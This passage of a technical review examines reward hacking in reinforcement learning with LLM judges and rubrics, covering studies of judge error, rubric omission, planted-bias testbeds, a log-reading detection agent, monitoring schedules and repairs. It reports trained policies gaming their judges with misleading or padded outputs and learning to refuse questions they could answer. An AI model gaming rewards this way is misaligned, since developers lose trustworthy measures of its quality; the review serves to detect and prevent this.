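The judges trained by reinforcement learning alone started from Qwen3 models that could already reason, but they didn't have the reference judge's reasoning to learn from. Liu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of the reasoning can be critical. This fits the earlier finding that training on verdicts alone makes a reward model's stated reasons worse.

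A less favorable explanation is that a judge imitating the reference's reasoning may also copy its mistakes. A policy that learns to score well with the judge would then score well with the reference too, whether or not its responses are good.

### When the reference judge is wrong too

The policies that scored best did so with outputs that misled both the training judge and the reference judge, so a high reference score doesn't prove quality. The rising scores show only that distilled judges gave the policies a reward closer to the reference judge's own, not that the policies improved.

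The team found the problem by reading the outputs. Revising the reference judge's instructions several times didn't solve it, and neither did changing the judge. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares responses, the Llama policy trained with the distilled 4B judge scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two policies didn't reach that level. GPT-4.1 wasn't used in the training, but it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b and may share some of its weaknesses.

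Judges that compare two responses instead of scoring one produced the same result. The reasoning version was 94.8% accurate against the reference and the non-reasoning version 90.0%. Only the policy trained against the reasoning version kept a high reference score, and it too relied on misleading outputs. Comparing every response in a group with every other made training about six times slower.

The reference judge also wasn't independent of the training judges. It never scored the policies during training, but its labels had shaped the training judges' scores, as had its reasoning in the best-performing judges. An independent check would need a grader with different information. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) comes closer to this. After training a retrieval policy on an expert rubric, the team had two judges from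 other model families rate the final answers. These judges never saw the rubric but had a correct answer for comparison. They ranked all the rubric-trained runs above the run rewarded on retrieval signals alone. Giving the judges a correct answer may well do more to make the check independent than choosing them from other model families.

### A study that favours judges without reasoning

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) got nearly the opposite result. They trained Qwen3 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on creative writing. At every size, the judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed test than those that answered immediately. But policies trained against the judges that answered immediately reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons.

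The average advantage was 126 Elo points, or about two wins in three comparisons on the usual scale. The interval excluded zero in five of the eight cases. Accuracy also predicted policy quality poorly within a single judge's training run. A 4B reasoning judge's checkpoint from step 250, which was 79.2% accurate, trained a better policy than its checkpoint from step 300, which was 82.3% accurate.

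The policies learned by online DPO, in which the policy writes two responses to each prompt and training favours the one the judge prefers. Online DPO differs from GRPO, and creative writing is a narrower task than the mixed instructions in the Meta and Yale study. But the two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning without distilled reasoning, a method that also led to hacking in the Meta and Yale study.

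The choice of reference judge may explain more. In this study the reference was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on Reddit users' votes on stories, that gave its verdict without reasoning. In the Meta and Yale study it was a model that reasoned at length. In both studies, the judges most like the reference trained the best-rated policies. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility about their own result. A small check with a different judge did not settle the question, since that judge preferred the policies trained by immediate-answer judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is compatible with no difference.

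So neither study can establish whether written reasoning makes a reward model safer to train against. Both are good evidence that accuracy on a fixed set of responses isn't enough to determine this.

### What a policy carries over to new questions

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used 814 training runs to test which of a judge's errors a policy will repeat on prompts it never trained on. The policies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

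When a grader's mistakes were specific to single answers, the policy exploited them only on the training questions. One artificial grader accepted 35% of wrong answers, using a fixed rule with no pattern. After the policy was trained, the grader accepted 83–85% of its wrong answers to the training questions, because the policy had memorised which ones would be accepted. On new questions the grader accepted 35–36%, as expected by chance.

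When the judge rejected correct answers to one kind of question, the policy learned to refuse other questions of that kind. Among the 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered 12 that asked for the capital of a former state, such as the Ottoman Empire. The judge, set to a strict threshold, rejected 11 of those answers. Answering such a question therefore earned about 0.08 on average, compared with 0.5 for "I don't know". After 120 steps, the policy refused 98% of the former-state questions outside its training data whose answers it had known. It still answered questions about present-day capitals.

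The judge rated "Rome" 96% likely to be the correct capital of the Roman Republic, but at this threshold it accepted only answers it rated above 98%. The policy could still produce the capitals too. With the words "I don't know" blocked, it correctly answered 94% of the capital questions it had refused.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance reused a judge's rejections at a more lenient threshold and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. A majority vote of five judges was no better than one strict judge, because the judges were uncertain about the same answers.

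This is experimental evidence for the distinction between random and systematic errors. It also suggests that a reward model's errors on a few prompts can harm the policy's behavior on many others. If the reward model marked down a dozen correct answers about drug doses, the policy might learn to avoid dosing questions altogether. That is an inference, because the policies here could always earn half a point by declining, and most reward models don't offer that option.

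### Shorter runs, checkable answers and cheap rewards

Some policies trained against a judge don't go wrong. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with a 27-billion-parameter judge that never saw the correct answers. The judge read each problem and response and estimated the probability that the final answer was correct, without writing any reasoning. They calibrated this probability on 1,024 labelled answers from other models.

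Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. If the policy had been learning to exploit the reward, the reward would have risen above the true accuracy. On MATH500, a held-out set of problems, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as when the answer key provided the reward (76.9%). With random rewards, accuracy reached only 72.8%, so the gain came from the judge and not just from more training.

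*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares several imperfect rewards over 150 training steps, on a task whose true reward a program can calculate exactly. Training against a language model judge raised the true reward from 0.731 to 0.865, and simpler rewards did worse. With one incomplete check as the reward, the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the check's score was 0.940. Another reward, which scored only the final decision, soon gave every response full marks, so GRPO had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

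*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar failure in an agent that answers questions by searching. The agent could earn separate points for searching, giving citations and following the format, even when its answer was wrong. By about step 1,000, the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one had dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%, while the reward stayed at about 0.50.

| Study and reward | Task | Length | Reward compared with a better measure |
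| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, non-reasoning judges | Open-ended instructions | Up to 1,200 steps | Most reach the top score while the reference score falls |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor, calibrated probability | Mathematics | 100 steps | Reward stays slightly below true accuracy |
| *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, incomplete check | Task with an exact true reward | 150 steps | 0.940 reported, 0.667 true |
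| *What Broke & Why*, points for behaviour | Answering questions by searching | About 1,000 steps | Reward holds while accuracy falls |

The calibrated judge scored without written reasoning, like the non-reasoning judges at Meta and Yale, yet its policy showed no sign of hacking, so a lack of written reasoning can't fully explain the hacking in the other runs. The length of training may also matter. In the mathematics run, the policy wrote 256 responses per step, or 25,600 in all. The Meta and Yale runs used batches of 1,024 for up to 1,200 steps, which comes to at least 1.2 million responses, about 48 times as many. Their policies had far more chances to find whatever the judge overrated. But the incomplete check failed within 150 steps, so a short run is safe only if the weakness is hard to find.

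The task probably matters too. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, and a judge with 27 billion parameters can often solve a problem that a policy with 1.7 billion can't. An essay can appeal to a judge in many ways that have little to do with its quality. The judge's size advantage was also smaller at Meta and Yale, where the largest training judge was less than twice the size of the Llama policy.

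Another difference is that Agnihotri and Kapoor didn't divide the rewards by the group's standard deviation, so a small difference in probability had only a small effect on the policy. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, and the mathematics result comes from a single run of one small policy.

That judge overestimated how often answers were correct when the prompts changed. In a second experiment, the policy trained only on the 1,758 problems it usually failed, with extra credit for the steps before the first error. The judge gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. It had been calibrated on answers to problems of mixed difficulty, and that calibration didn't carry over to harder ones. The policy still improved, to 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the same problems with the answer key. The judge accepted 9–10% of wrong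 answers throughout the 50-step run, so the policy hadn't learned to exploit the overestimates in that time.

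## Monitoring a training run and locating the fault

When a policy's scores from its training judge rise but a more reliable grader's scores for the same responses don't, the cause may be judge error or rubric omission. In judge error, the judge credits a response with something the rubric asks for but the response lacks. In rubric omission, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric leaves out something that matters. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, argues for separating the two because a better judge fixes only judge error.

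*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) is the most direct attempt so far to separate judge faults from rubric faults during training. It reports two comparisons. In the first, the training judge and a panel of stronger judges graded the same responses with the same rubrics, so any disagreement came from the judges. In the second, the panel compared responses both with and without the rubric, so a change in its preference pointed to the rubric.

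### The panel and the two training judges

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used gpt-oss-120b, with all other settings the same. The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 never supplied a reward.

To choose the training judges, the team had several candidates grade the untrained policy's responses to 1,000 prompts in each subject. It compared the candidates' marks on each criterion with the panel's majority vote.

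| Judge | Subject | Agrees with panel | Credits what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel credits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Medicine | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Science | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

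The paper calls the fourth column the false-positive rate, but each row adds up to 100%, so its figures are shares of all criteria. The usual false-positive rate, the share of unmet criteria that a judge credits, must be higher. If half the criteria in science were unmet, GPT-4o-mini's usual false-positive rate would be about 40%.

A judge's error rate can also change as the responses change. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge working without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once a stronger model was writing them. They recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.

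### How much of the new credit is false

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison every 25 training steps, on the current policy's responses to 300 held-out prompts in each subject. They looked only at newly credited criteria, which the training judge had marked as unmet at the previous checkpoint but marked as met at the current one. These criteria show what the policy has just learned to earn credit for.

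exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria on two prompts. The verdicts are invented.

| Newly credited criterion | Weight | Panel members who accept it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bicarbonate: recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | 0 of 3 |
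| Bicarbonate: explains why only a partial correction is safe at first | 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Child's fever: says when to seek urgent care | 3 | 1 of 3 |

A criterion counts as false credit only if all three panel members reject it, which keeps the measure conservative. Only the first criterion meets that test, so the exploitation rate is 5 ÷ 12, or 42%. If two rejections were enough, the third criterion would also count and the rate would be 8 ÷ 12, or 67%.

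| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the whole panel rejected about two-thirds of the policy's new credit. The training judge's scores kept rising, but the panel's reward rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then fell to 0.36 at step 450. When the team repeated the run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

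HealthBench scores, graded by a model outside the panel, showed a similar pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

#### Reading the rate

The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy gains false credit no faster than before. Suppose it gains 60 points of deserved credit and 40 of false credit between two early checkpoints, then 20 and 40 between two later ones. The rate rises from 40% to 67% only because real improvement has slowed. The developer should log the amount of false credit as well as the rate.

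Some new credit also appears by chance, because a policy words its answers differently each time. Grading two sets of responses from the same checkpoint, as if one came from a later checkpoint, would show the rate when the policy hasn't changed.

The panel also makes mistakes. The team compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 marks per subject. Panel members had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak one scored 76.3 and 74.5. Since the strong judge agreed with experts about as well as the panel did, there is little reason to assume the panel is right whenever the two differ. Some of the 15–28% under the strong judge may be the panel's own errors. The paper calls its rates a lower bound, but they are one only if the panel is nearly always right when it unanimously rejects a criterion.

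The rise under the weak judge is better evidence, because a constant bias in the panel would shift the whole curve without making it climb. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the same logic in *Rubric Dropout*. They grade a policy with two judges every 20 steps and check whether the gap between the scores widens, whatever its size.

Each configuration was also trained only once, so the steady rates under the strong judge don't guarantee that another run would be steady too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with an exploitable judge in which five of ten runs collapsed, although the runs differed only in random seed. The contrast between weak and strong judges is more credible than any single curve because it appeared in both subjects.

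### Three kinds of judge error

GPT-5.4 read the training judge's and the panel's explanations for each case of false credit, then described in one sentence what the judge had failed to enforce. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the 53,447 cases into three kinds. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of error | Share | Criterion | What the response contains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The judge accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | The dose, but no time period |
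| The judge treats something implied as if the response had stated it | 34.6% | Explains why only a partial correction is safe at first | "Start with a partial dose", with no reason |
| The judge accepts something related but less exact | 29.4% | Warns that rapid correction is dangerous | "Acid–base balance needs careful attention" |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. The paper suggests that the errors reflect general limits of grading by rubric, not the weaknesses of one model. Some of the similarity may come from the method, since GPT-5.4 described every error and a smaller version of it sorted them into types.

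In all three kinds, the judge begins a relevant check and doesn't finish it. We would expect this from a reward model that reasons too little, but the study didn't measure how much the judges reasoned. Forcing longer reasoning, as in the earlier tests of depth, would show whether the judge withdraws the false credit.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. The developer puts the rubric in the policy's instructions, samples ten responses to each prompt, and calculates how likely the policy is to write those responses with and without the rubric.

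self-internalization gap = average over responses of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

If the two averages were −0.80 and −0.50 (invented figures), the gap would be −0.30. On a geometric average, each token would then be about 74% as likely without the rubric as with it. A gap of zero would mean the rubric makes no difference to how likely the responses are. As the gap moves towards zero, the policy is learning to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

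This is a sensible target because policies do much better when they can read the rubric. On the medical prompts, the untrained policy earned 0.75 from the panel with the rubric and 0.25 without it. The responses written with the rubric also have to stay good during training, because the gap could close if they got worse. In the two weak-judge runs, where this was most likely, the panel's reward for these responses stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science.

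Within each of the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly. The turning points are more informative. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of the run, even when the panel's reward had already begun to fall.

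The measure needs a rubric for every monitored prompt and access to the policy's probabilities, and a peak is visible only after the policy has passed it. It also doesn't show which criterion is going wrong.

A more serious limit is that the gap measures progress towards following the rubric, even if the rubric is bad. If the rubric has no criterion covering dangerous doses, the gap can close while the policy learns to recommend them.

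### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for rubric omission by comparing the untrained model's responses to 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it rated the responses without the rubric.

The published counts, which leave out ties, give slightly different figures of 86% and 82%. The panel's preference switched from the trained model to the untrained one on 304 (70%) of the 432 remaining prompts. The same three models judged both ways, so a weak judge can't explain the reversal.

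The ratings without the rubric show what changed. They run from 1 to 7, averaged over the three judges.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

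With rubrics like these, an extra sentence can raise a response's score and rarely lowers it. A response to the bicarbonate question could give the right dose, explain the danger of rapid correction, and then add a wrong potassium dose that no criterion covers.

The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to absence. The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 there, and the panel's preference switched to the untrained model on 33% of prompts. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two sets of prompts and rubrics differ in other ways and nobody varied the weights alone.

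The trained model's HealthBench score still rose by about half. HealthBench is graded by rubric, so a rising score there can't rule out rubric omission, and some of the monitoring has to be done without a rubric.

Judges without a rubric aren't neutral either. Their instructions were to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate response. This may be right for medical advice, but it penalises almost exactly the trained model's weakness and so favours the untrained model. No human experts made the same comparison. Each of the three judges separately preferred the untrained model, on 68% to 73% of prompts, so the overall preference seems more reliable than the exact percentage.

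#### What rubrics tend to omit

In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence from rubrics written by language models. They collected 12,147 pairs of policy responses in which a judge, comparing the two without the rubric, preferred the one with the lower rubric score. The tasks covered medicine, law, finance and science.

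A language model sorted the pairs by cause. In a third of them, the higher-scoring response contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalised. For example, a market-entry report written by the policy counted the whole market as the company's own revenue but scored 0.68, while the better report scored 0.32. Loosely worded criteria accounted for 29% of the pairs, and answer keys that were wrong, outdated or too narrow accounted for 14%. In at most 1%, the rubric had failed to ask for some useful content. These shares cover only cases where the rubric failed, so they don't measure how often rubrics fail.

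Loose wording makes it hard to tell judge error from rubric omission. If a criterion asks for a response that "mentions the risks in some way", a judge that credits a passing mention has arguably applied it correctly. The panel's members would probably disagree about such a criterion, so the developer should log how often they do. Frequent disagreement on one criterion suggests that the developer should review its wording before attributing the fault to the judge.

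### Testing detection with planted biases

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking began, which makes it hard to say whether a monitor noticed in time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL that plants a known bias in the reward:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the response has the planted feature, otherwise 0)

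The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and medical prompts, with one planted feature per run. The feature was a particular choice of words, a format, a warm closing phrase or a passage of self-praise. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the feature was rare for that kind of prompt, and the policy probably didn't produce it often enough to learn that it raised the reward.

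The team dated the onset to the first step at which the reward exceeded the ordinary score by a set margin and the feature appeared in a set share of top-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of margin and share and used the step that came up most often. The onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478.

Hacking started sooner when the feature already went together with good responses. The team measured this over the first 60 steps:

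odds ratio = odds that a good response has the feature ÷ odds that a poor response has it

On the medical prompts, warm closings had an odds ratio of 1.02 and hacking of them began at step 68, while self-praise had an odds ratio of 0.57 and hacking of it began at step 460. The same ordering held across all three hacked runs on each kind of prompt. A developer with a list of suspected cues could calculate these ratios early in a run and watch the cues with the highest ratios most closely.

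#### An agent that reads the logs

The same paper introduces the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, or RHDA, a language model with tools for searching training logs. It receives the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the ordinary judge's scores or the planted feature. It compares early responses with late ones, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, measures how common it is at the steps in between, and narrows down when the shortcut began.

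| Detector | Total error over six runs | Runs missed | Cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RHDA, better version | 120 steps | 0 | About $0.05 |
| Claude Code (a general coding agent) with Claude Opus | 274 steps | 0 | $1.56 |
| Fixed monitor that judges 16 sampled steps separately | 217 steps, over the three runs it detected | 3 | Under $0.01 |

RHDA's average error was 20 steps. Comparing checkpoints seems essential, since a closing phrase looks suspicious only once it has spread to most responses. In a trial with a different underlying model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and dated the onset to step 631, where the shortcut was most obvious, although the reference onset was step 116.

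The test included only the six runs with hacking, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The agent also worked from finished logs. The planted features were things a policy adds to its responses, but when a reward model stops checking doses, the policy may instead leave out a calculation or warning, which is probably harder to notice than a new catchphrase.

### A procedure for a live run

The developer needs a fixed set of held-out deployed prompts, with good rubrics that the policy never sees. About 300 prompts were enough to show the trends in the Scale AI runs. The schedule below is a proposal based on these studies.

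| What to log | How often |
| --- | --- |
| Training reward, response length, invalid verdicts, and the responses themselves | Every step |
| The training judge's and the panel's marks on the same responses, including false credit by criterion and split panel verdicts | Every 25 steps |
| The self-internalization gap | Every 25 steps |
| The panel's preference between the current policy and the starting policy, without a rubric | Every 50 steps |
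| Expert verdicts on a sample of the panel's marks and preferences | At the start, and whenever the scores diverge |

Checking every 100 steps would be too slow, because hacking in CHERRL could begin by step 68. If the panel is too expensive to run every 25 steps, the developer can calculate the gap that often and run the panel only when the gap stops closing. The comparison without a rubric still has to run on its own schedule, since the gap can't reveal rubric omission.

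If a reward model receives no rubric on deployed prompts, its failures there can't come from misapplying one. The developer can repeat the earlier test of supplying a rubric, this time the panel's, to tell whether the model lacks the criteria or fails to apply them. If the reward model gives only a total score, the developer can't calculate an exploitation rate but can track within-prompt accuracy instead, using the panel as the reference.

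| While the training reward rises | Likely fault | What to examine next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The panel's score with the rubric also rises, and without the rubric it prefers the current policy | None visible | Expert verdicts, in case the panel shares the judge's errors |
| The panel's score with the rubric is flat or falling, and false credit is growing | Judge error | Which criteria gain the most false credit, and which kind of error is most common |
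| The panel's score with the rubric rises, but without the rubric it prefers the starting policy | Rubric omission | What the preferred responses avoid that no criterion penalises |
| The panel's members often split on the same criteria | Loose wording | How experts read those criteria |

A run can have both main faults, a weak judge and a rubric that omits important qualities. In medicine, the overall rating that one judge gave without a rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 points after training with the strong one. Replacing the weak judge removed more than half of the decline, and the rubric's omissions may account for much of the rest.

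#### When to stop

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that stops a run after two consecutive declines in an outside evaluation. In their simulator, the rule stopped 99% of the runs with reward hacking and 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping after a single decline ended many more runs, while waiting for four ended almost none. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, but evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%. The simulated scores followed preset curves with added noise, so the results are more useful for understanding the trade-offs than for predicting error rates in real runs.

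Noise is more likely to produce a series of falling scores once a policy stops improving. If the policy's true quality is constant and each measurement has independent random error, three successive scores will fall in order one time in six. Ending the run then loses little, because the policy wasn't improving anyway. Stopping on a false alarm does more harm while the policy is still slowly improving, so the developer should first grade a second set of responses from the same checkpoints.

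The same rule can apply to the panel's score with the rubric and to its preference without one. The developer should pause the run as soon as an expert confirms that false credit is spreading on an essential safety criterion, such as a safe dose, regardless of the averages. After any stop, the developer should go back to the best checkpoint that passed both comparisons. After two consecutive declines, that checkpoint is at least two evaluations old, so the developer has to save checkpoints throughout the run.

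## Choosing a repair and testing it

The right repair depends on the fault that monitoring has located. If the judge misapplies a sound rubric, the simplest repair is to use a stronger judge, as the contrast between Scale AI's two training judges suggests. Other faults need changes to the reward model's training, the rubrics, or the way criteria combine into a reward.

| Diagnosis | Repair | Main cost |
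| --- | --- | --- |
| The reward model misjudges deployed prompts or the policy's new responses | Train it on both, sometimes without a rubric, and on its own mistakes | New labels and retraining |
| A good rubric restores its accuracy | Generate rubrics for deployed prompts and check them | Several model calls per prompt |
| It ranks ordinary responses well but not the best ones | Refine the rubrics by comparing excellent responses | Responses from stronger models |
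| The policy learns to exploit particular criteria | Drop random criteria at each training step | Almost none |
| The policy makes up for a serious omission with easy points | Give credit for related criteria only when all of them hold | One rewrite of the rubrics |

Changes to GRPO's advantage formula can limit the damage from some reward errors, but they can't supply a missing check.

### Training the reward model on its weak spots

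The most direct repair is to add deployed prompts with labelled responses to the reward model's training data. Some of the responses should be recent ones from the policy, since judges trained on weaker models' responses tend to lose accuracy on stronger models' responses.

Some of these examples should have no rubric, so that the reward model has to decide for itself what to check. It could still learn a superficial cue instead, which is a reason to reward sound justifications as well as correct verdicts. Varying the layout of the rubrics and making some of them incomplete or wrong should also stop the model from depending on them.

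The closest published training mix is in *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026), which trained reward models on about 5,000 pairs of responses without a rubric, and on most of the same pairs again with a helpful rubric and with a misleading one. The results don't show whether this mix made the models better at judging without a rubric, so withholding rubrics is still an untested repair for shallow reasoning. Pang and Wang's experiment on policies offers some support for it, because adding a different kind of problem to training made their model reason more carefully on unfamiliar problems.

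#### Searching for the reward model's own errors

Labels are expensive, so it helps to focus labeling on cases the reward model gets wrong. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use the reward model itself to find these cases. Their method, REFORM, searches for good responses that score too low and bad responses that score too high.

To find good responses that score too low, REFORM generates text with a language model that follows the preferences in the data. At each step, it takes the model's most likely next tokens and picks the one that gives the unfinished response the lowest reward. A second term in the selection rule is meant to keep the text fluent. The finished response should still be good, because each token was a likely choice for a model that follows the preferences. To find bad responses that score too high, REFORM uses a model trained on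 reversed preferences and picks the tokens with the highest reward.

REFORM starts from the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently. It keeps a new response only if the reward model misranks it against the original response it is paired with. Retraining used about 10% more pairs than before. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy when responses contained padding, repetition or misspellings, though they did slightly worse with changes in capitalisation. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the losses were three and nine pairs.

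REFORM was tested on reward models that output only a number, and the tests altered the responses without changing the kind of prompt. Using it on a reasoning reward model would be impractical because the model would have to write a trace for every candidate token. A developer could instead sample whole responses and keep the pairs on which the reward model disagrees with a panel. This would also avoid another weakness of REFORM, which assumes that each new response is as good or bad as intended. A model trained on reversed preferences sometimes writes a sound answer, and retraining would then teach the reward model to give that answer a low score.

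### Generating rubrics and checking them

If a good rubric restores the reward model's accuracy, the developer needs rubrics for deployed prompts, but having experts write one for every prompt is usually too expensive. A poor rubric can also be worse than none. Kawabata and Sugawara tested this on 300 difficult pairs. For each pair, a base model had written at least one rubric that GPT-5 rated good and one that it rated poor.

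| Rubric given to the reward model | Accuracy, Tulu 3 8B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred response from the other one, so some of this difference follows from the definition of a good rubric.

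Their method, C2, teaches the reward model when to ignore a rubric. A base model writes 16 rubrics for each labelled pair, and C2 measures how each one changes the base model's

margin = ln(probability of the correct verdict) − ln(probability of the wrong verdict)

In an invented example, the correct verdict has a probability of 0.6 without a rubric (margin 0.41). One rubric raises the probability to 0.9 (margin 2.20) and another lowers it to 0.2 (margin −1.39). C2 labels the first rubric helpful and the second misleading. One model learns to write rubrics like the helpful ones. The reward model learns to label a rubric before giving its verdict, and if it labels the rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without the rubric.

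When 90% of the rubrics were poor, the Qwen3 version of C2 was still about 70% accurate, compared with 52% for a reasoning reward model without this training. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens, but it still led by about two points on RewardBench when the ordinary reward model used the same number of tokens on repeated votes.

GRPO can't use C2 unchanged, because C2 writes each rubric after seeing the two responses it will compare. GRPO needs one rubric for the whole group; otherwise, differences in reward could come from the rubrics rather than the responses. The C2 experiments used DPO to train their policies.

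In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues train a generator to write rubrics from the prompt alone. To create its training data, a language model reads a preferred and a rejected response and writes criteria that explain the preference. The same model then judges the pair with those criteria, and the team discards the rubric if the model picks the rejected response. With a generator and a judge both trained from Qwen3-8B, accuracy averaged 70.1% over several benchmarks, compared with 57.7% when the untrained model did both jobs. The filter is fairly weak. A rubric that led to random verdicts would pass half the time, and one that rewarded tidiness would pass whenever people had preferred the tidier response.

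#### Attacking a rubric before the policy does

A rubric can pick the better response in a pair and still leave a gap that a policy could exploit. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for such gaps before training. One model writes a response meant to pass every criterion despite a serious defect. A second model checks the defect without seeing the rubric. A third revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the flawed response now fails a criterion and a reviewer approves the change. The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

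In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. The original rubric covers only the name of the capital, so the response gets full marks until the revision adds the missing check.

Accuracy on nine sets of response pairs averaged 77.1% with the revised rubrics and 70.1% with rubrics written directly from the prompt. It was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing an actual flawed response. The number of criteria per rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark, so longer rubrics don't explain the gain.

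The *OpenRubrics* generator averaged 68.0% in this comparison, below direct prompting. But it had 8 billion parameters, while the directly prompted rubrics came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the result is weak evidence about whether training a generator is worthwhile.

The team also trained three policies with GRPO on 2,000 real user prompts, so the results are some of the most relevant evidence for deployed prompts. On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, the Qwen3-4B policy's score rose from 35.3 to 37.9 with the revised rubrics and to 36.0 with the direct ones. The policy's gain was smaller than the gain in accuracy on pairs.

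One model performed every step of writing and revising the rubrics. If it lacks the information that rapid correction of acidosis is dangerous, it probably won't generate the unsafe bicarbonate response as an attack or detect the danger in such a response. Using a model from another family to confirm the defects and having experts check the rubrics for high-risk prompts should reduce this problem.

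### Telling the best responses apart

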